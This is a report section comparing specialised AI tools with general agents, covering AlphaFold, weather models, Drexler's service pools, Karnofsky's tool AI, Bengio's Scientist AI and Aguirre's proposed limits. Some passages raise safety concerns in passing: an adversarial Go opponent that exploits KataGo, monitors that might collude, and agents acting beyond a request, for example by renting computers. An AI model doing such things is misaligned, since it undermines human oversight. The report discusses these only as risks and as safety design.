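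AlphaZero stops working when the format changes. For example, a position on a 9-by-9 board would no longer fit the network's input. The method also needs an exact simulator, which exists for chess but not for a negotiation. Even when the rules stay the same, self-play can leave weaknesses. KataGo, a superhuman Go program built along the same lines, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that Tony Wang and colleagues trained to exploit it. Human amateurs easily beat that opponent, but it won against KataGo by steering it into a kind of position it had rarely met in self-play.

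### Folding proteins and forecasting weather

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and their order largely determines how it folds. Finding the folded shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, takes the chain as a string of letters and looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines this evidence with what it learned from about 170,000 known structures and refines its answer in several passes. It returns the coordinates of the atoms, with a confidence score for each part of the chain.

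In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which the organisers hold back newly solved protein structures until all predictions are in. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences. It tends to return one shape for a protein that switches between several, and it predicts the effects of single mutations poorly. It also couldn't make its own training examples as AlphaZero did, so it relied on an archive of known structures that few other tasks can match. At the often-quoted figure of roughly $100,000 per structure, that archive had cost laboratories about $17 billion.

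Weather forecasting has a long record for AI models to learn from, because meteorologists have reconstructed the state of the atmosphere for every few hours since the 1940s. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model, AIFS, alongside the physics-based model it had developed over decades. AIFS uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. Repeating this step 40 times, with each prediction fed back in, produces a ten-day forecast. The Centre reports that AIFS is up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

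But AIFS still gets its starting state from the physics-based system, and learned weather models do worst in extreme conditions, when a forecast may matter most. A 2025 comparison led by the statistician Zhongwei Zhang found that the Centre's physics-based model beat several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Learned models have no examples of unprecedented temperatures to train on, but the laws of physics still apply at them.

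### Whether human intelligence is itself specialised

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the whole field should follow this pattern. They think it is a mistake to aim for "general" intelligence on the human model, because human intelligence isn't general. Evolution tuned people to walk, see and plan, and people mistake these skills for generality because they can't perceive what they lack. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and most people can't find their way by echo as bats do.

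Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected in December 2025 that LeCun's version of this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is equally true of every machine. The problems that matter here are the ones people care about, and among those, one person can learn to drive, keep accounts and nurse a sick child.

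Their mathematical argument relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learner can be best at everything. Suppose a rule labels each of three cards 0 or 1, and a learner has seen two of the labels. Half of the rules that fit those labels make the third label 0 and half make it 1, so averaged over all possible rules, every method of guessing is right half the time.

However, that average covers every possible rule, and nearly all of them are noise. Real tasks have structure, and they often share it. The theorem rules out a system that learns everything perfectly, which nobody needs, but it leaves open how well a single system can do useful work.

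Goldfeder and colleagues' better evidence is *negative transfer*, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for its capacity. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common. Contract law and tax law have much more in common than proteins and laundry, so the argument is stronger for scientific instruments than for office work. They also make an exception for a broad system that develops specialised internal parts and sends each request to the right one. Some large language models already work this way. Because of that exception, the argument leaves open whether people will end up using one system or many.

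Instead of general intelligence, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. AlphaZero shows a difficulty with this measure. It learned chess in nine hours, but it played 44 million games, which would take a person playing one game an hour without sleep about 5,000 years. The hours matter for chess, but the number of examples matters far more for running a school, where each example takes years to arrive.

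A machine that could quickly learn any useful task is close to what most people mean by a general one. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal still requires generality, though in learning tasks rather than performing them, so they have not shown that the field can do without it.

### Services that build services

Eric Drexler proposed something similar seven years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but he spread the learning over many systems. He calls his model *Comprehensive AI Services*. A service is a task, such as translation or speech recognition, that a system performs for a person or another program. Larger services use smaller ones, as a building firm uses electricians.

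Suppose a hospital wants Welsh captions for its surgical training videos and no such service exists. One service interprets the request and asks how literal the captions should be. Another suggests combining speech recognition with translation. A testing service finds mistranslated surgical terms, so a development service collects examples, trains a better translator and tests it. The hospital gets its captions, and the new translator becomes another service that others can use.

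Drexler's main step is to treat building AI services as a service too. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing a network design, preparing data and checking results. If AI can automate human tasks one by one, it can automate these. The pool of services can then extend itself to any new task, and Drexler regards this open-ended ability to develop new abilities as general intelligence. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

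The services that build translators are also products, and other services build better versions of them, so the collection of services improves itself. Last year's code-writing service might work with a test-writing service and a data-cleaning service to produce a new code-writing service, after which developers retire the old one. People can approve each replacement, and no program has to rewrite itself or aim to create a successor. In this report's terms, this is successor design carried out by many programs, with each replacement product as a new generation. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for a self-sustaining acceleration applies unchanged, because it depends on how much AI helps research, not on how many programs provide the help.

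Drexler thinks this route is easier than building a single self-improving agent. Any firm able to build such an agent would already have tools that could improve AI directly, and would have little reason to combine them into one opaque system. Separate parts are easier to test and can check each other's output. Pursuing other aims would also waste computing in a part optimised for a bounded task.

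The argument for full automation starts from the premise that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks. AI research is a human task, so the argument assumes that it can be automated rather than proving it. Anyone who doubts that machines can acquire research taste will reject the premise. But Drexler does show that someone who accepts the premise needn't expect a single agent to do the work.

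Automated research also might not deliver every service a client wants. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title recalls Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The development service faces this problem with every new request. For example, unless someone who knows both Welsh and surgery judges the hospital's captions, the service will optimise whatever proxy it has for that judgment.

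Drexler writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. A pool of services good enough to build anything could build a self-improving agent, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.

### Ten thousand small models for the price of one

Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) that in 2019 he did not foresee how broad language models would become. In his revised picture, large general models break work down and hand the pieces to small specialised ones. To support this, he argues that the computing needed to train a model grows with the square of its size. Training takes computing in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and the best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters. The same amount of computing could therefore train one large model or many much smaller ones.

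| Models | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1 unit |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 units |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 units |

By this estimate, the fleets can hold 10 to 100 times as much information as the single model, and each small model is much cheaper to run.

The last column, which follows from Drexler's scaling rule, shows that the 10,000 small models would need 100 times as much distinct text as the large one to fill all that capacity with different knowledge. Much of that text doesn't exist. The small models would also each have to learn the same basics. If grammar, arithmetic and common sense took up all 5 billion of a small model's parameters, it would have no room for its speciality. If they took up 4 billion, each model would have 1 billion left, and together the models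 would hold about 10 trillion parameters' worth of specialised knowledge, or 20 times as much as the large model instead of 100.

Developers can reduce the repetition by fine-tuning copies of a shared general model, but then most of the specialised models' knowledge comes from a general one. Drexler himself points out that creating a good cardiology model takes cardiologists to choose the data and judge the results, and few of them know how to train models. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle, but says the results so far are limited.

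He gives the working example of Biomni, from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The combination can do far more than any of its parts, but it relies on a general model to coordinate them.

### Who divides up the work

The hardest question for the services view is whether that general model is optional. In 2019 Drexler proposed representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, much as online shops match searches to products. A request would go to the nearest service. If none was close enough, it would go to a slower, broader service that could train a new service, and if that failed, to an automated research system. This could work well for requests that resemble earlier ones.

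A collection of specialised systems doesn't help much with a problem that nobody has divided up yet. If a town's tap water begins to taste of metal, the cause might be the chemistry of the water, the age of the pipes, a change of supplier, or a faulty sensor at the treatment plant. Each possibility needs a different specialist, and the first result will determine what to ask next. If the chemistry comes back normal, somebody has to decide whether to doubt the sample, the laboratory or the complaints.

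Trying every combination of services is impractical, since a hundred services can form 970,200 ordered chains of three, and a thousand can form almost a billion. Combining good specialists also doesn't guarantee a good result. If a job passes through ten specialists and each handover has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time, even if every specialist does its own part perfectly.

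Drexler's best answer is that human organisations already combine specialists to do work that no single member fully understands. No one engineer understood everything about the Moon landings, and coordinating a chemical plant takes only a little of what its chemists and accountants know. In Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing AI models generate plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and separate systems monitor the results. He thinks critics and monitors would be unlikely to collude because they have opposing jobs.

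The comparison overlooks the fact that everybody in an organisation has general intelligence. An accountant who receives an invoice for 40 tonnes of gold instead of 40 grams will check with someone, whereas AlphaFold, given a sequence with a typing error, will predict the structure of the wrong protein. People in a firm correct the plan as they work, through thousands of small acts of common sense. In a pool of narrow services, only the coordinator could do this.

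Dividing up an unfamiliar problem seems to take general intelligence, meaning broad knowledge and the ability to notice when a plan has stopped making sense. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler nearly concedes this by calling generality a specialised role. But the coordinator needn't be superhuman at anything. For example, it has to know that a test for lead exists, roughly what the test can show and when to distrust it, but it doesn't have to be able to perform the test. A competent generalist with thousands of superhuman specialists could solve problems that no person or present-day organisation can. Specialised systems could therefore together exceed human intelligence well before any single system surpassed people at everything.

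If the generalist is a person, the specialists can remain tools, though the whole system can work only as fast as people can read results and decide what to ask. If the generalist is an AI system, it is an agent, at least while the job lasts. Drexler warns that such a coordinator could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Testing it alone would then reveal little about what it could do.

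### Tools at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and their institutions will continue to do the coordinating, and that this will set the pace. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything and still count as normal technologies. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they criticise both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". According to Aalborg University's summary for students, the essay predicts that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions will be able to keep people in control.

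The mechanism is a delay between invention and use. In slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: new methods, such as language models; products, such as an AI code editor; early adoption; and a later stage in which people change how they live and work. He adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Electricity followed this course. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Large productivity gains arrived about 40 years after the first power stations, once firms had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

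The delay seems to vary a great deal among the specialised systems described above. The first learned weather models to rival physics-based forecasts appeared in late 2022, and the European Centre was running its own by early 2025. It could compare both kinds of forecast with the actual weather every day, and it changed little else about its work. AlphaFold's predictions reached biologists just as quickly, but a drug designed with their help still has to go through years of clinical trials. Institutions adopt a tool fast when they can check it easily and keep the old one running beside it. Narrow systems become superhuman under the same conditions, so they may spread faster than electricity did.

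Slow adoption also doesn't keep a machine from surpassing people. AlphaZero played far better than any human before anyone outside DeepMind could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ability in a laboratory changes little by itself. In a May 2025 post, they argued that general intelligence is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. Their September 2025 guide to the essay still compared AI with normal technology.

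This is a reasonable forecast for hospitals and courts, where mistakes harm outsiders and the law slows everyone down. It is weaker for AI research, where the institution that would have to change its habits is the AI company itself. The company needs no licence to let a model write its training code, it can often measure the result within days, and its competitors are doing the same.

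## Whether general agents displace specialised tools

AI companies increasingly choose to build agents rather than tools, and many of their customers use one general model when they could buy a separate specialised system for each task. An agent can be specialised, as a driverless taxi is, but most of the systems that companies now promote as agents are general models.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

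The best-known case for keeping powerful AI as a tool comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of the charity by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute expected a future AI, far more intelligent than people, to reshape the world to maximise some measure of success, and it wanted to find a measure that people could live with. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred experts had checked the institute's design, and he asked why anyone should build such a machine at all.

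His alternative was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and tricking the user would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by dividing their work into two steps. In the first, the program calculates which action would score highest, given a fixed set of data. In the second, a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the code that carries out the action, however advanced the calculation becomes.

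Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed such programs as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Karnofsky had tried to distinguish his idea from oracles, because the institute usually used that word for an agent that people confine and question.

Language models keep the steps in Karnofsky's description separable, since a model only writes text and other software has to act on it. But when a model advises running a command, its text already includes the command, so a customer can add the execution step in an afternoon if the developer leaves it out.

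### What an agent gains by acting for itself

A later reply to Karnofsky is that agents will beat tools economically, even if tools are possible and safer, because an agent acts without waiting for a person and can choose its own data, computation and experiments.

Suppose an agent can finish a job in ten minutes by taking 100 steps of six seconds each. If a person takes a minute to approve every step, the job takes 110 minutes, and few firms would accept that for work that rarely goes wrong. If the person approves only the five steps that spend money or delete something, the job takes 15 minutes. Karnofsky suggested something similar for collecting data, with programmers dropping human checks as experience showed them to be unnecessary. Reducing approvals this way is sensible, but it gradually turns a tool into an agent.

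The gain from choosing data can be much larger. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest whole-number temperature, from 1 to 1,024 degrees, at which a glue fails. Working upwards from 1 could take more than a thousand tests. Testing near the middle of the remaining range each time takes only ten, because each result halves the range. However, a tool can recommend the next temperature as well as an agent can, and ten approvals take little effort. Many systems also learn mostly from records collected in advance. A translation app on one phone will never see as many sentences as its developer can gather from millions of users. The agent's advantage is greater for skills like operating a website, where the useful data is what happens after each click.

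An agent can also spend a second on an easy question and an hour on a hard one. Defenders of tools can accept this, because a tool can vary its computation too. AlphaZero's search examines some lines of play more than others, and the program still returns one move and stops. Choices about computation become a problem only when they lead the system to act beyond the request, for example by renting more computers.

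How much human review slows research depends on how long each experiment takes. If a cell culture takes two weeks, an hour of review adds about 0.3% to the time. If a robot can test a chemical mixture in five minutes, the same hour makes each round 13 times as long. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from ARIA, describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that already design experiments, run them and use the results to start the next round. ARIA, which funds research in Britain, sees this as only a beginning.

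The economic argument is strong for software, where steps are fast and mistakes are often reversible, but much weaker for clinical trials and bridges.

### A scientist that wants nothing

The most detailed design for a powerful tool comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The group's proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no preferences, and would act only by giving probabilities.

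One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data and weight them by how probable they are. Another would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If one theory has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that a drug works, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next.

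Bengio and colleagues also explain how it could choose experiments, which is supposed to be an agent's advantage. A useful experiment is one whose result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For an experiment *e*, theories *T* and possible results *R*, the expected *information gain* is the average of

log₂(P(*R* given *T* and *e*) / P(*R* given *e*))

over the theories and results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result with the same confidence, the gain is zero. If one gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the gain is about 0.53 bits, and if they make opposite predictions with certainty, it is one full bit.

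There are too many possible experiments to calculate the expected information gain from each, so a neural network would learn to estimate it. The Scientist AI generates the training examples by picking a candidate experiment and a plausible theory, then sampling a result as if the theory were true. A second network learns to propose experiments, suggesting those with higher estimated gains more often. People can then decide which ones to run. This answers the claim that good experiments require an agent, but it doesn't reduce the delay while people decide.

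The larger difficulty is that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding the result into the next question. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system estimate the risk of each answer and withhold any answer whose risk is above some limit. But they acknowledge that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

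Even a system that only predicts can affect events. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. One remedy is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. That removes the opportunity to influence events, but the answer may be wrong if people do see it.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training such a system is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous one. The main condition is that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Separate code that people can inspect would handle searching and using other software. Three and a half weeks later, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to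 train and evaluate core components at scale. The safety argument is therefore more developed than the evidence on whether a full-size Scientist AI would be as useful as an agent.

### Tools by decision

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes legal limits on AI. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow a bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is extremely capable at one thing. He would also allow systems with two of the properties, under careful management. He wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that has all three at or above the level of the best humans, at least until people know how to control it.

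Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by building specialised tools instead of general agents. Nuclear physics, for example, already has physicists, so in his view it needs better instruments more than it needs AI physicists. He admits that some cures would arrive later. He also expects people to combine limited components into larger, capable general systems that remain under human control.

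To bring this about, Aguirre proposes caps on the computing used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. Modular systems may take more engineering than a single huge network, which implies that without a limit on computing, developers may well find the huge network easier. One reason for the caps is that they would make modular systems the practical choice. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that isn't easy to turn into an agent.

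Bengio says the argument that we need agents presents a false choice, but TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google are investing heavily in them. Bengio and colleagues agree with Dan Hendrycks that competition selects for more autonomous systems. When people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to win a race for power, he answered that security measures should stop them. None of these defenders of tools relies on the market alone to choose them.

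### From school contests to research problems

Mathematics allows a direct comparison of specialised and general systems because both have attempted the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean and learned by a method based on AlphaZero's, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days.

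A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model solved five problems in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. The contest's own markers confirmed its score of 35 points, enough for gold. Google had given this version extra training on mathematics and some hints about this kind of contest, so its success didn't come from general training alone. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model, but former medallists recruited by the company marked its answers. The start-up Harmonic also reported five solutions from Aristotle, a specialised system that produces proofs a computer can check.

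General models have since gone well beyond school mathematics. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The slight difference between the two sets explains very little of the increase. The problems have answers that a program can check, so the score shows less about the ability to pose a good new question.

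METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take on each task and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough.

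Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an unsupervised system. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is a rough guide, because real failures cluster on particular kinds of task, but it helps explain how a model can do impressive work over a whole day and still be a poor choice for a short task that must almost always succeed.

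### Where specialised systems keep their lead

Chess is the clearest case. In August 2025 Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. The best chess programs, such as Stockfish, were rated some 2,400 points higher. Newer general models may play much better, but developers have little reason to close the gap when a general agent can run Stockfish.

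The European Centre's weather model and AlphaFold each take a kind of data that a language model rarely handles directly, such as a grid of pressures and temperatures, and return a result in a form their users need. They also take little computing to develop compared with general models. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

A university that could never pay for a general model can still build the world's best system for its own kind of measurement. Most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. Companies also lead in weather and climate models.

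Specialised systems can do a lot with little computing and data, partly because their designers build in facts about the task. Suppose a network has to turn one weather map of 100 by 100 points into the next. If every point on the new map has its own connection to every point on the old one, the network must learn 100 million numbers. But air obeys the same physics everywhere, so the network can instead apply one 3-by-3 pattern across the whole map and learn only nine numbers. Real weather models use many patterns and other designs, but they save computing and data in the same way.

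General models benefit from *transfer*, meaning that training on one task helps with another. A model that has learned to follow an argument in court judgments needs fewer examples to follow one in a medical paper. Transfer helps most where data is scarce, since fifty examples of a task are too few to train a separate network for it.

Broad knowledge also matters for tasks that look narrower than they are. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small system can drive with reasonable reliability, but driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it. Someone could add a rule about balls, but they would have to think of thousands of other rules too.

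Training costs also favour general models. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and does 10,000 kinds of task acceptably, building a separate system for each kind at $500,000 would cost $5 billion. The general model is cheaper if it handles more than 2,000 kinds of task. Most firms also have many tasks that are too rare for anyone to build a specialised system for them.

### A million invoices

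For common tasks, a specialised tool can cost less than a general model. Suppose a company has to extract the amounts and dates from a million invoices. It can send them to a general model for 5 cents each, or spend $30,000 on a small system that reads each one for a tenth of a cent. The general model makes mistakes on 1% of them and the small system on 2%, and each mistake costs $1 to correct. With these made-up figures, the general model costs $60,000 in total and the small system $51,000.

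| | General model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $0 | $30,000 |
| Reading a million invoices | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Correcting mistakes | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $51,000 |

The specialised system wins by $9,000. The number of invoices at which the two cost the same is

building cost / difference in cost per invoice = 30,000 / (0.06 − 0.021)

or about 770,000. A company with half a million invoices should use the general model.

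A change in the general model's price or the cost of a mistake can reverse the result. If the general model's price fell by half, the company would need more than two million invoices to justify the small system. If a mistake cost $10 instead of $1, because suppliers got angry and a clerk had to phone them, the general model would be $81,000 cheaper overall despite its higher price. A specialised system that was more accurate as well as cheaper, like a chess program, would clearly be the better choice.

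General models also make specialised ones cheaper to build. If an agent could write the code, label the training examples and test the small system for $3,000 instead of $30,000, the break-even point would drop to about 77,000 invoices. Aguirre notes that companies are already distilling large models into smaller, more specialised ones because the large ones are expensive to run. So as general agents improve, people may build fewer specialised systems by hand but use more specialised systems overall.

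### An agent with a box of tools

Companies increasingly combine general agents with specialised tools. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how the uses of language models have broadened from answering questions to assisting people and then to acting as general agents that use tools. One such use is deep research, in which an agent gathers and processes information to help people investigate a problem.

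To let a model use other programs, a developer gives it a description of each one and the format for requests. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues, perhaps with another request.

Suppose a farmer asks whether to harvest the wheat before Saturday. The agent gets a forecast from a weather model, reads the moisture sensors in the field, and runs a program that estimates the loss if it rains. When the weather service improves its model, the farmer gets better advice without anyone retraining the agent. This resembles Drexler's pool of services, with a general model coordinating them.

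In this arrangement, the general agent still depends on specialised systems for answers, but it may replace them as the product people use directly. The farmer no longer opens the weather service's website, and the agent's developer can switch to another forecast without the farmer noticing.

If the combination recommends harvesting on Thursday and stops, it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, despite the requests it made along the way, but it is an agent if it goes on to hire a combine harvester. The same software may do either, depending on a setting or on how the farmer worded the instruction.

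Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, doubts that an "autonomous tool" makes sense. A tool serves somebody else's purpose, while a tool-user has its own, and he thinks a machine becomes uncontrollable to the extent that it is autonomous. But he conflates the freedom to choose means with the freedom to choose ends. The farmer's agent chooses which forecast to consult, but the purpose is still the farmer's. Bruiger himself says that any priorities in a system belong to its programmers unless it is truly autonomous, as organisms are.

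Bruiger's more useful test is whether a system can reprogram and physically modify itself, which he thinks could put it beyond human control. The farmer's agent can do neither. An agent that edits its own code meets half of this test, and Bruiger would place it in an ambiguous zone between tools and tool-users. He already puts ordinary neural networks there because nobody can fully specify what goes on inside them.

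An agent is also more like a tool when its job is short. Once it has booked a harvester, for example, it has no goal left until the next request. If the farmer instead tells it to keep the farm profitable until further notice, it keeps pursuing that goal, and as it makes more decisions, the farmer may find it harder to say which of them followed from the original instruction.

A general agent that calls a weather model may replace a farm adviser, but it isn't the adviser's successor because it doesn't descend from one. Such a combination of agent and tools becomes part of a line of successors only when somebody uses it to develop the next model, as AI companies now do. An agent that writes training code by calling a compiler, a search engine and a testing program works in the same way as one that calls a weather model. They differ in the job they do, so a law that restricted a type of software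 could miss the difference.

### How far businesses have gone

Large firms are adopting agents fairly quickly. A McKinsey survey published in August 2026 found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were extending agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit.

The profit figure may reflect the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since a firm can install an agent long before it reorganises work around it. Some agents may also not be worth their cost. Neither figure shows that agents are displacing specialised software. A bank that adopts an agent to answer customers' questions still has a separate program to detect fraud, and the agent may send that program more requests than the bank's staff did.
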